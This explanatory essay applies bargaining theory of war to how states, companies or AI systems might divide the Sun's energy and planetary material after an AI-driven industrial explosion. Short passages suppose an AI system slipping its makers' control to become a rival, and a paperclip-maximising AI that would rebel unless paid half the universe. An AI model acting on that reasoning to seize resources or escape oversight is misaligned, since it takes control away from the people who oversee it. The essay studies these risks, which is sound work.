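# War or bargain: how rivals with advanced AI might divide the solar system

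## What would be divided, and why war over it is a puzzle

In political science, the bargaining theory of war treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing and both know that fighting will do them great harm, yet they fight instead of agreeing on a split. Scholars developed the theory to explain wars between states over land, trade and thrones. The same reasoning applies to the energy of the Sun and the matter of the planets, moons and asteroids, which advanced AI might bring within reach of several rivals at about the same time.

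### The size of the prize

The Sun radiates about 3.8×10²⁶ watts. Earth receives about 1.7×10¹⁷ watts of that, or one part in 2.2 billion. Humanity uses roughly 2×10¹³ watts from all sources, equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. One second of the Sun's output would cover consumption at today's rate for about 600,000 years. Even a 1% share of that output would be more than 20 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

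Collecting that energy would take a great deal of material. Mercury has a mass of about 3.3×10²³ kilograms, a little over a twentieth of Earth's. It lies close to the Sun, which makes it the usual candidate for supplying a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and together capture a sizeable part of its output. The asteroid belt contains far less material, about 2.4×10²¹ kilograms, but most asteroids have such weak gravity that lifting material off them would take very little energy.

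Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating outer space or any celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Governments disagree about how far this ban extends. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own and sell what they extract from an asteroid, on the view that mining a body differs from owning it. The treaty does not say how to divide space or its resources, and no court or police force stands ready to enforce it.

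### How advanced AI brings the question near

Nobody can collect these resources on any scale today. The case that this could change within decades rests on an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows very fast once AI and robots can build more of themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make this case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Once AI contributes as much as humans do, total research effort would grow at an unprecedented rate. They think a century's worth of technological progress would then probably fit into ten years.

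That progress would extend to robotics. In today's economy a new machine still needs people to run, supply and repair it, so the supply of labour limits output however many machines a country buys. If AI and dextrous robots could do almost all skilled work, that limit would disappear. Machines would mine the ore, make the parts, assemble more robots and build the factories and power plants for still more machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that output could then double every few years or even every few months. They add that populations of living things, which also copy themselves, sometimes double in days or weeks.

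Other estimates are similar. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which alone might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, as workers become roughly twice as productive, organisations run about three times better, and twice as many people do manual work. Robots then replace human manual workers, and with present physical technology their factories could copy themselves about once a year. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. In the last stage, very small machines build things close to the limits that physics allows. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also estimates a doubling time of roughly one year, using standard data on US industry.

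Growth at that pace would soon reach Earth's limits. Human energy use would have to double about 13 times to equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and about 44 times to equal the Sun's full output. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach the first level in about 13 years. Warming would become a problem sooner, because the energy we use ends up as heat. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees. To keep growing, industry would have to move off Earth.

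MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that this move would take the form of an "all-out race to grab resources". A country or company that got there first could turn a temporary technical lead into a lasting material one, and come to dominate the others without fighting them or taking anything they already had. Their historical parallel is Russia, which expanded its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and which still draws power from the land it took. They don't say how long a race in space would last, but the growth rates imply that it would be short. When output doubles every year, a rival who starts three years late has one-eighth the output of the leader; when output doubles every six years, the same delay leaves the rival with about 30% less. They think clear rules agreed in advance would help even without a world police force, since other countries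 would be more willing to step in against an obvious breach while they still could.

Companies and AI systems could be contestants alongside states. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to join in, and think a company at the technological frontier might even build an automated army from scratch, though states have mostly kept military power to themselves. An AI system could become a contestant in its own right if its goals differed from those of its makers and they lost control of it. Below, "actor" means any state, company, coalition or AI system able to fight for, or claim, resources beyond Earth.

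This forecast is uncertain, since nobody has built a factory that copies itself or mined an asteroid for profit. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it "fairly likely" that AI will match the best human researchers within a decade or two, but they decline to say how fast industry would grow at its peak. They also expect growth to start gradually, because people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots. Davidson and Hadshar call their own work a rough research note. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker support than it looks, because two come from the same research group and all three extrapolate from what industry can do today to what it could do without human workers. A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought the shortest possible doubling time in *The Industrial Explosion* might be far too low for factories that run on solar panels. Panels do have to return the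 energy that went into making them before they can power anything new.

A contest also requires rivals who arrive within a few years of one another, because a first arrival with a lead of decades would have nobody to bargain with. The forecast is therefore a reason to take the possibility of a contest this century seriously, but it isn't enough to date one.

### Fearon's puzzle

Neither the enormous prize nor the lack of a government in space to prevent war is enough to explain why such rivals would fight. The political scientist James Fearon showed why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Wars cost lives and resources, and both sides know this before they start. Whatever settlement a war ends in, both would have been better off agreeing to it without fighting, so an explanation of war has to show what kept them from making that deal.

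His argument takes a few lines of algebra. Let the whole prize be worth 1, and let x be the share that goes to actor A, so that actor B receives 1 − x. If they fight, the winner takes everything. A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b, both expressed on the same scale as the prize. Someone who cares only about the average result would then value war as follows:

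- A expects p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a, which is p − a.
- B expects (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − b, which is 1 − p − b.

A does better with a deal than with war whenever x is greater than p − a. B does better with a deal whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, which is the same as x being less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to war whenever A's share lies in the bargaining range, between p − a and p + b. The width of this range is a + b, the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so the range exists whenever fighting causes any loss. Changing A's chance of victory, p, shifts the range without changing its width.

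Suppose that A is somewhat stronger, with p = 0.6, and that war would inflict losses of 0.10 on A and 0.15 on B. War is then worth 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 to A and 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B. Each side will accept any share larger than its war value, so both prefer peace under any split that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75 of the prize. The two war values add up to 0.75, so fighting would destroy a quarter of the prize's value, which the two sides can share by staying at peace.

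The example also shows that a large prize is not enough to make war rational. Both actors expect to gain from this war compared with getting nothing, A by 0.50 and B by 0.25, but each would do better with a deal. War makes sense only if its expected gain exceeds what a settlement offers, and when war has costs, there is always some settlement that both sides prefer to it. The lack of a government in space does not explain war either. It explains why actors can use force, but not why they would choose a method that leaves both worse off than a deal would.

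The algebra does not determine which division within the range the rivals will choose. B would like A to receive 0.51 and A would like 0.74, so they still have much to disagree about. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows B's costs exactly, A will ask for 0.75, the most B would accept rather than fight, and there is no war. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal theory, notes that a split in proportion to military strength always falls inside the range. Here it would give A 0.60 and B 0.40, which is better than fighting by 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B. An impartial mediator could propose this split, and both would agree if they shared the same view of the odds. It would hold even without a binding treaty, as long as neither gained an advantage by striking first.

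### Three ways in which the bargain can fail

Wars still happen, and Fearon identified three obstacles that could stop even sensible actors from reaching a deal inside the range.

**Private information** is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other cannot see. Fearon imagines two players who can either divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If they agree that the odds are even, each values the fight at $30, and any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 is better for both. If each is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them. At most one of them can be right, but talking may not settle which, because a player who gains by looking strong will claim to be strong whether or not it is true. Fearon emphasizes this incentive to bluff or conceal, because without it the two could share what they know.

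**Commitment problems** arise when one side cannot convince the other that it will keep a bargain once it could gain by breaking it. Suppose A promises to leave Mercury to B, but ten years later A's industry has grown to ten times the size of B's, and A can demand Mercury as well. B can foresee this from the start. Because no one can make A keep its promise, B may decide to fight while it still has a chance, even if both sides would prefer the original division to a war.

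An **indivisible stake** is a prize that loses its value, or cannot be held, if it is shared. Fearon's example is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, the immediate trigger of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Only one person could hold the throne, so there were few possible settlements, and perhaps none within the bargaining range. Fearon considers indivisibility the least convincing of the three explanations for war, because states can usually compensate the loser with money or concessions elsewhere, and can in principle draw lots or take turns. Powell (2006) went further and argued that a bargaining range exists even when a stake cannot be split, since both sides would still prefer a lottery to a war. But there may be no assurance that the loser of the draw would respect the result, which makes the problem one of commitment.

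### What the model assumes

Fearon's result rests on three substantive assumptions. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, the stake is divisible. Third, the actors are either risk-neutral or risk-averse. A risk-averse actor prefers a guaranteed share to a gamble with a somewhat larger average payoff, so it accepts a wider set of deals. Fearon thinks the third assumption is reasonable because rulers normally want to keep what they hold, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception.

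Baliga and Sjöström make further simplifying assumptions in their survey, and they note that other researchers have relaxed each one. They assume that there are two sides, each side acts as one person with one set of aims, neither misperceives the situation, neither has to choose between weapons and consumption, and a war ends the game permanently. The assumption of two sides would probably fit a contest for the solar system poorly, since several states and several companies could be involved. Two of them might agree on a division that a third had reason to overturn, and alliances can form to deter an aggressor or can become aggressors themselves.

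Treating each side as a single self-interested person leaves out the leader who gains from a war while others bear its costs. Fearon sets such cases aside in his first footnote, though he calls them very important in practice. In the example, suppose that war would bring A's ruler popularity or emergency powers worth 0.20 of the prize to him. His net cost of fighting changes from 0.10 to −0.10, and the lower end of the range rises from 0.50 to 0.70. Deals still exist between 0.70 and 0.75. If the private gain were 0.30, he would refuse anything below 0.80, B would refuse to give more than 0.75, and the range would be empty. The puzzle depends on a + b being greater than zero, so it disappears if one side's net gain from war exceeds the other's net cost.

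MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that dictators today depend on supporters who can desert or overthrow them, and that an army of loyal machines would end that dependence. A ruler with such an army would be closer to the single decision-maker in the model. The people who would suffer in the war would also have less say over it, so less of its cost would be counted in a, the number on which the decision depends. The range would shrink, but it would not close as long as the ruler had anything of his own to lose.

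Someone moved by honour, hatred or faith may regard compromise itself as a defeat and put no value on 60% of the prize. Baliga and Sjöström cite the economist Christopher Blattman's argument that pride or ideology can remove all hope of a settlement, and they concede that such a war would no longer be a waste to those who fight it. Sunlight is less likely than Jerusalem to arouse such feelings, because it has no shrines or history of martyrs. An AI system is harder to judge, because its rivals might not know what it valued or whether it counted the destruction of its machines as a loss.

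Fearon defended his simplified actors by arguing that one cannot measure how much folly or bad politics contributes to war without first knowing what sensible actors would do. He also reported evidence against the simplification. If leaders judged the odds as the model supposes, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes lead them to conclude that the rival is militarily stronger than they had thought. Such refusals often change leaders' opinion of an enemy's willingness to fight, but Fearon knew of no clear case, in any international crisis, in which one had changed their opinion of who would win.

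## How much room for a deal a prize this large leaves

In the earlier example, A had a 60% chance of winning, and war costs of 0.10 and 0.15 left room for any deal that gave A between 0.50 and 0.75 of the prize. Those costs are fractions of the prize, so, as Fearon notes, they depend on what a war could win as well as on the damage it would do. Two states with little to gain from beating each other would have large costs in his model even if neither expected much harm. When the prize is as large as the solar system, damage that would deter a war over a province might count as a very small cost.

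### Costs that stay fixed and costs that grow

Suppose the prize becomes a thousand times larger, while a war would still destroy the same factories, cities and armies. Suppose also that both actors value resources linearly, so that twice as much is exactly twice as good. A's loss from war then falls from 0.10 of the prize to 0.0001, and B's from 0.15 to 0.00015. The bargaining range shrinks to between 0.5999 and 0.60015. Two actors who agreed exactly on the odds could still find a deal, but even a small disagreement could prevent one. If A put its chance of winning at 60.1% and B put it at 60%, A would demand at least 0.6009 and B would offer at most 0.60015.

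The real ratios are more extreme. An actor that valued energy linearly and cared about nothing else would give up all the sunlight that reaches Earth for an extra billionth of the Sun's output, which is about twice as much energy.

Some costs of war grow with the prize, however. A war in space would destroy solar collectors as well as cities, and a larger swarm has more collectors to destroy. A war might also kill both sides or ruin the industry they needed to reach the prize, leaving nobody able to use it. If q is the chance of such an outcome and war has no other costs, war is worth (1 − q)p to A and (1 − q)(1 − p) to B, which leaves a range of width q. With q = 0.1 and p = 0.6, the range runs from 0.54 to 0.64, whether the prize is a province or a star. For linear actors, the room for a deal depends on the fraction of the prize that a war would put at risk.

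Delay is another loss of this kind, and its size depends on how patient the actors are. The Sun will shine for about five billion more years, so a ten-year war would waste about two billionths of its remaining output. An actor that cares as much about the distant future as about the present would hardly notice. An actor that discounts the future by 5% a year would lose 39% of the prize's value by waiting ten years. Patience usually helps people cooperate, but here it narrows the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war.

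### Half for certain or an even chance of everything

For most people, twice as much is less than twice as good, which makes them risk-averse. Fearon notes that if both sides are risk-averse, some agreement is better for both than war, even when fighting costs nothing. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper about deals that rivals could strike before AI overtakes human abilities, Fin Moorhouse shows how much difference risk aversion can make.

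In his example, the US and China each control 10 units of resources. Unless they agree to share, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival or group of rivals can constrain its holder. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser would fall to 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them. The winner ends up four tenfold increases above the loser, so at even odds the gamble is worth two tenfold increases above 1 unit on average, the same as a certain 100 units. An equal split would give each side 5,000.

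Any division that gives both sides more than 100 units is therefore better for both than the gamble, so either side's share could be anything from 1% to 99%. If the odds favour A by 60 to 40, the gamble is worth 2.4 steps to A and 1.6 steps to B. A would accept anything above about 251 units and B anything above about 40, so nearly every division of the 10,000 is still better for both. Linear actors facing the same odds would demand about 6,000 and 4,000 units, leaving no room for a deal. These figures leave out war damage, so the whole range comes from each side's wish to avoid ending up with almost nothing.

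Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also argues, without the algebra, that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. A linear actor would value the two equally. In Moorhouse's model, the 80% chance is worth the same as a guaranteed 1,585 units or so, a fifth of the 8,000 from the certain share.

A larger prize now leaves more room for a deal. If the winner stood to gain 10 million units instead of 10,000, an even chance of winning would be worth about 3,160 units to each side. That is 0.03% of the total, compared with 1% before. The engineer Eric Drexler reached a similar conclusion in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* by examining how much an actor gains from greed. If two actors each hold half of everything and the total grows by 50%, an equal split multiplies each side's holdings by 1.5, while grabbing 90% would multiply one side's by 2.7. On a logarithmic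 scale, the grab brings almost two and a half times the gain of the equal split. If the total grows a thousandfold, the multiples are 1,000 and 1,800, and the grab brings only about 8% more than the equal split.

Drexler adds the condition that the actors must decide on the whole expansion at once. An actor with purely logarithmic utility gets the same benefit from raising its share from 50% to 90% at every scale, and that benefit looks small only beside the enormous gain that both sides can already count on. If the rivals settled the Moon this decade, the asteroids in the next and Mercury after that, each round would look like a modest expansion, and greed would be tempting each time.

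Moorhouse's numbers also depend on how much the loser keeps. If it kept 1,000 units instead of 1, perhaps because the winner let it live comfortably on Earth, an even chance of winning would be worth about 3,160 units out of 10,000. Both rivals would then prefer a split to the gamble only if each got between 32% and 68%. A rival that expects the winner to be merciful is therefore less eager to settle.

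The logarithm is itself one choice among many. Economists use a number, θ, for how quickly extra resources lose value: 0 means that they never do, 1 gives the logarithm, and higher numbers mean a steeper fall. Applying different values of θ to Moorhouse's gamble at even odds gives these results:

| θ | Certain amount as good as an even chance of 10,000 units or 1 | Shares that both sides prefer to the gamble |
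|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 5,000.5 | none |
| 0.5 (square root) | 2,550 | 26% to 74% |
| 0.7 | 1,217 | 12% to 88% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 100 | 1% to 99% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.02% to 99.98% |

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) found the same sensitivity in a related gamble. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) In its model, a planner acting for the whole population weighs much faster economic growth against the chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, kills everyone. The planner accepts almost no risk of extinction when θ is 1.5 or 2, but far more when it is 0.7 or 1. So the logarithm is not an extreme assumption. Many people may be more cautious than Moorhouse supposes, which would make the case for sharing stronger for them.

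### Who would value the solar system this way

The logarithm describes ordinary self-interest well. A second house adds less to a person's life than the first, and a millionth adds almost nothing. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* explains why such tastes may matter less as wealth grows. Most people have some goals that a modest fortune can satisfy and others that it can't. Once they have satisfied the first kind, they spend further wealth on whichever goal's returns diminish most slowly. That might be an ideology or a moral cause, since helping two million people could be twice as good as helping one million. It might also be a selfish goal. Someone could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies.

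This could undo the benefit of a large prize. An actor with logarithmic tastes might also support a cause, and value every 1,000 units spent on it as much as a tenfold increase in its own wealth. It would keep roughly the first 434 units for itself and spend the rest on the cause. If the winner takes 1,000 units and the loser keeps 1, this actor will accept as little as about 4% of the total instead of an even chance of winning. It needs about 39% if the prize is 10,000 units, and 49.99% if the prize is 10 million. The cause outweighs its self-interest when the prize is vast. Two such actors would find a deal easiest at some middling size and would behave almost like linear actors when dividing a star.

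It is hard to judge how common these linear goals are. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that the world's billionaires could spend about $800 billion a year without touching their capital, and that they give about $50 billion of it to charity. The paper treats this as weak evidence that greater wealth will not shift spending toward altruism. This evidence doesn't show whether the other 94% goes toward goals that a larger fortune would satisfy. Much of that money stays invested, and an heir or a government could later spend it on goals that no fortune could satisfy.

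The range of possible deals can be wide even if only one side is risk-averse. If A's utility is logarithmic, B's is linear and A has a 60% chance of winning, A will accept anything above 251 of the 10,000 units, while B insists on about 4,000. A's share can then lie anywhere from 2.5% to 60%. But A's caution also weakens its bargaining position, because a rival who understood how much A feared losing everything could demand up to 97% of the prize.

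Linear actors can also gain from agreeing on how to use resources, even when they can't gain from agreeing on shares. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a case in which people each value a private good a thousand times as much as a good that everyone values. If a million of them pool their resources to make the shared good, each gets a million times more of it than they could make alone, and is a thousand times better off than if they had all made their private goods. But two rivals who pooled everything would get only twice as much of the shared good as either could make alone, so they would gain only if each valued it more than half as much as its private good.

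AI systems could fall at either extreme in how they value additional resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes a system that wants as many paperclips as possible and has an even chance of seizing the universe. If it values resources linearly, it will try unless it is offered at least half the universe. The paper proposes training AI systems so that resources quickly lose value for them. One of its example systems prefers a 51% chance of receiving $394 to a 50% chance of unlimited wealth. Such a system will still rebel if it thinks it is more likely to succeed than to be paid.

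Recent tests give some indication of how current AI systems treat risk. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 treated a sure 7.57 tokens as equal to the gamble. The figure for GPT-5.6 was 9.49, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. They found that newer models mostly pick the option with the higher average payoff, whether the prize is money or computer chips. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 more cautious still, with very high rates of refusal, so more capable models are not necessarily more risk-neutral.

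This is weak evidence about how an AI system would bargain over the Sun. The test used only even odds, and the researchers warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a system does when it acts on its own. The stakes were also tiny, and an actor can be risk-neutral about small bets but cautious about large ones. Another example system in *Risk-Averse AIs* is nearly indifferent between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, yet it would choose a 51% chance of about $4 million over a 50% chance of unlimited wealth.

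### Rivals who care about the gap

A larger prize does not help someone who only wants more than a rival has. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of a person who wants more galaxy-sized works of art than a cosmic rival. If both sides care only about rank, one side's gain is always the other's loss, however large the prize is.

Scholars of international relations have long argued about how much states care what their partners gain from a deal. Liberal institutionalists hold that states mainly pursue absolute gains, and that international institutions can help them cooperate. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the realist Joseph Grieco replied that states have no government to protect them, so they worry that a partner who gains more from a deal will later use the difference to gain power over them. He wrote a state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own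 gain, W is its partner's gain and k measures how much it cares about the gap.

Putting Grieco's formula into the bargaining model narrows the range from a + b to (a + b)/(1 + 2k). Moving one unit from B to A changes the gap between them by two, so each side cares more about how the prize is divided. Each side's own losses in war also deter it less, because the other's losses partly make up for them. With k = 1, the range in the original example is about 0.083 wide instead of 0.25. It closes completely only if both sides care about nothing but the gap.

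Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the disagreement to the situations states face, not to fixed differences in what they want. A state that wants only its own prosperity still has to watch a rival's gains if the rival could use them to attack it, but it can ignore them if an attack would be hopeless. On this view, k depends as much on military technology as on national character. Drexler believes that actors with very unequal resources could still be secure from one another, but he doesn't argue for this, and he concedes that a desire for power over others would remain a problem. If he is right about security, the realist objection would lose most of its force in space, but if extra collectors can readily become weapons, a thousandfold larger prize would make the gap between rivals more dangerous.

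The contrast between absolute and relative gains can also mislead, as the political scientist Steven Miller argues in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024). He gives the example of the territorial dispute between China and India. If India accepts the present line, China keeps what it has and India gets less than it wants, however much goodwill follows. Any division of a good is relative in this sense. Fearon's model already includes this, since whatever A receives B does not, and it still leaves room for a deal.

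Anything that widens the gap between two rivals in one's favour is bad for the other, but if there are five rivals, one that refuses a good deal because its partner would gain slightly more may fall behind the other three if they keep trading.

### Why the deal is easiest before anyone leads

Moorhouse defines the surplus from a deal as the total prize minus the smallest amounts the two sides would accept instead of gambling on a war. At even odds, each side would accept 100 units out of 10,000, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. As one side becomes more likely to win, the surplus shrinks because that side's minimum rises by more than the other's falls. The surplus is 60% of the prize when the favourite has a 90% chance of winning, 37% at 95%, 9% at 99% and zero when the favourite is certain to win. At 99%, the favourite would accept no less than about 91% of the prize, and the other side would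 settle for about 0.01%.

Both sides prefer an equal split to war over a wide range of odds. Half of the prize is 5,000 units, which is worth about 3.7 steps out of four, so both accept an equal split as long as each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. For linear actors with war costs of 0.10 and 0.15, the equal split works only while A's chance is between 35% and 60%. Powell (1996) gives the general rule for such cases: the risk of war depends on how far the existing division departs from the distribution of power, and equality alone does not reduce it.

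Waiting reduces the expected surplus from a deal even when one side is already stronger. Suppose that the US has an 80% chance of winning and that news next year will move that chance to either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. The surplus today is about 8,409 units. Next year it will be either 9,353 or 6,016, which averages 7,685. The average falls because a shift toward even odds adds less to the surplus than an equal shift away from them removes. Moorhouse shows that waiting lowers the expected surplus for any starting odds, as long as both sides share the same estimate and neither expects it to drift in a particular direction.

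The US, as the leader, may still want to hold out. If the two sides always split the surplus evenly, the US would receive about 5,790 units now and about 6,150 on average by waiting a year, while China's share would fall from 4,210 to 3,850. Moorhouse answers that China can offer the US a larger share now, enough to make up for the expected gain from waiting. For example, the US could take 6,100 and China 3,900, and both would prefer this to waiting.

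In this case, however, the gain from hurrying is small. Both sides together would give up only about 150 of the 10,000 units to settle this year instead of next, because a deal next year would still share out the whole prize and waiting only makes the shares less predictable. If they never made a deal, they would lose the 8,409. The main reason to agree early is therefore the danger that one side will pull decisively ahead before they sign. When industry doubles every year, that could happen within a few years, and both sides might fail to recognise it until afterwards.

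### Deciding too soon

People who make an early deal will know little about what they are dividing. They may not know what space resources are good for, what their successors will want, or whether they can trust the AI systems that advise them. Moorhouse takes this objection seriously. People can regret a bargain because they were unlucky, as they can with any insurance, but also because they realize their reasoning was bad from the start. He gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth. Most citizens, short of money and new to share markets, sold theirs for almost nothing, and a small group of insiders became enormously rich.

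Moorhouse replies that refusing to decide would not keep the question open, because in his model the alternative to sharing is a single winner who settles everything alone. An autocratic winner could impose its own narrow values, with nowhere left to escape them. If two systems survived, people could compare them, and groups with different values could engage in moral trade, each giving up what it cares less about for what it cares about more. People who are unsure which values are right should therefore prefer a divided future to staking everything on one set of values. Moorhouse also suggests that early deals could cover only who owns what, leaving each side time to decide how to use its share.

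The reply has weak points. In a comment on the forum summary by Forethought and finm (2026), *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, OscarD argued that two camps expanding into space could threaten each other, go to war or waste resources in a race to claim them. He would prefer the US and China to build one AI system together, with each having some influence over its judgements. A deal between two powers is also pluralist only compared with rule by one, since other countries would have no more say in it than Africans had when European governments partitioned the continent.

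Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that wise deals would probably look quite different from anything people can design today. He suggested agreeing only on general principles and trusting wiser successors to interpret them fairly. That would reduce the risk of locking in a foolish division, but it would give the weaker side less protection, because the stronger side might end up deciding what counted as fair.

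Others would make the commitments temporary. *How to Make the Future Better* recommends restricting claims in space for now and requiring governments to renew any major agreement after a set period. It cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, whose interim agreements helped persuade countries other than the US to join. Moorhouse points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica would be.

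Temporary terms carry the opposite risk. Rivals who know an agreement will soon expire have a reason to race for a stronger position, because the new terms will reflect any lead one of them has gained. In Moorhouse's model, a power that would have accepted half the prize at even odds would insist on at least 91% if its chance of winning had risen to 99% by the time the agreement expired.

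## What happens without a deal: war, a race, or being shut out

How much each rival demands depends on what it expects if the talks fail. The rivals could go to war over the Sun and the planets. They could also build as fast as possible and keep whatever each reaches first, without attacking one another. Or one of them could get into space ahead of the rest and keep them out.

### How the alternative changes the bargain

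Open fighting would probably start on Earth and in orbit around it, where the rivals have their factories, launch pads and satellites. It would hurt many people who have no part in the conflict. Banks and ships depend on satellites, and Novelly (2026) warns in *Space war looms* that a war in space would cripple the world economy.

In the earlier example, war was worth 0.50 of the prize to A and 0.25 to B. Suppose that a race would end with A holding 60% of the resources and B 40%, and that each would waste 0.05 of the prize on duplicated effort, guard machines and equipment launched before it was ready. The race is then worth 0.55 to A and 0.35 to B. Both prefer it to war, so neither attacks. For both to prefer a deal to the race, it must give A between 0.55 and 0.65 of the prize, whereas any share from 0.50 to 0.75 would do if the alternative were war. The less a race wastes, the narrower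 the range of deals both sides would accept, but the less harm is done if they fail to agree.

A lopsided race would change this. If A could expect 98% of everything, B's 2% would be worth much less to it than the 0.25 it expects from war. B would fight instead of racing, and A knows this, so failed talks would again lead to war. A's advantage in building then doesn't improve its bargaining position unless it also makes A more likely to win the war. B would have to attack before A turned its new industry into weapons, so a race can lead to preventive war, in which a side attacks now because it expects to be weaker later.

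If A shut B out of space altogether, B would get nothing, so it would accept this only if it expected to do no better by fighting. With war costs of 0.15, that is the case once A's chance of winning reaches 85%. Below that, an attempt to exclude B would start a war.

### Growing past a rival without attacking it

A country might come to dominate the others by growing faster than they do, a possibility Tom Davidson examines in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Two economies growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. The US economy is about eight times the size of the UK's, and would still be after a century of equal growth. Davidson thinks larger economies could grow faster than smaller ones once output can buy more labour in the form of AI and robots.

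Davidson illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k sets the pace of growth. Suppose A starts with 0.6 of world output, B starts with 0.4, and k is 1. At t = 1.5, A produces 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 and B produces 0.4/(1 − 0.6) = 1. A has grown tenfold and B only two and a half times, so A's share has risen from 60% to 86%. By the time B has tripled, A's output under the formula is infinite. This is impossible in a real economy, so the formula can only apply until growth reaches the limits of technology, energy or materials. Davidson also notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth by much.

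A country on such a path has no need to attack anyone. Its position improves every year, it breaks no treaty, and a war would put its lead at risk. Its rivals, whose share is shrinking, do have a motive to use force, but Davidson deliberately leaves out whether they would. Commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a reader argued that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, in developing AI could outgrow everyone else. But this would work only if the others neither attacked it nor cut off its trade.

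Trade makes outgrowing harder. If the US has a quarter of world output and the other three-quarters trade freely among themselves, they form the larger economy and will outgrow the US. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson considers this plausible for a country that leads in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would put the US at about 70%. The US and its allies already have more than half. But no country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips pass through many countries during production. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover.

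Davidson is much less sure that a leader could stop others from copying its technology. Followers can buy, steal or take apart what the leader had to discover. AI also needs physical equipment and workers, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US. American AI might therefore direct workers in a German factory to build the first self-copying robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson thinks a bloc determined to outgrow authoritarian countries might block such sales, as might a small group that had seized power. Otherwise, he expects the technology to spread.

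Members of a winning bloc might also worry about being shut out later. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer a rule against anyone doing it. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop any part of its own economy from breaking away. The first reply seems weaker when the prize is the Sun, because allies who agree about democracy may still disagree about who owns Mercury.

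A company would find it harder. Davidson imagines one that has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of machinery, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its machinery doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. He thought this unlikely because he expected doublings to take about a year at first, but he later added that it would be more plausible if AI research sped up dramatically beforehand.

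A lead in technology fades once technology reaches its limits and other countries catch up, but a country that had claimed 90% of the solar system's energy in the meantime would stay ahead. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output would get about 60% of the new resources or more than 90%. The answer depends largely on how much of an advantage a head start in space gives.

### How a swarm grows

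A solar collector in orbit around the Sun can power machines that mine the material for more collectors, so a swarm of them can grow exponentially. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, analyzed a plan in which machines would take Mercury apart and turn its material into collectors, whose energy would speed up the mining. They assumed that each collector would take five years to build, and estimated that the mining would last about 31 years, with 99% of the material coming out in the last four.

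A hundredfold increase in four years is one doubling about every seven months. The project would therefore look small for most of its duration. A million tonnes of equipment would have to double about 48 times to match the mass of Mercury. That would take 48 years at one doubling a year, 29 years at one every seven months and four years at one a month. The swarm would be only a thousandth of its full size ten doublings before completion, but it would already collect 3.8×10²³ watts. That is about 2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, or 19 billion times the power humanity uses.

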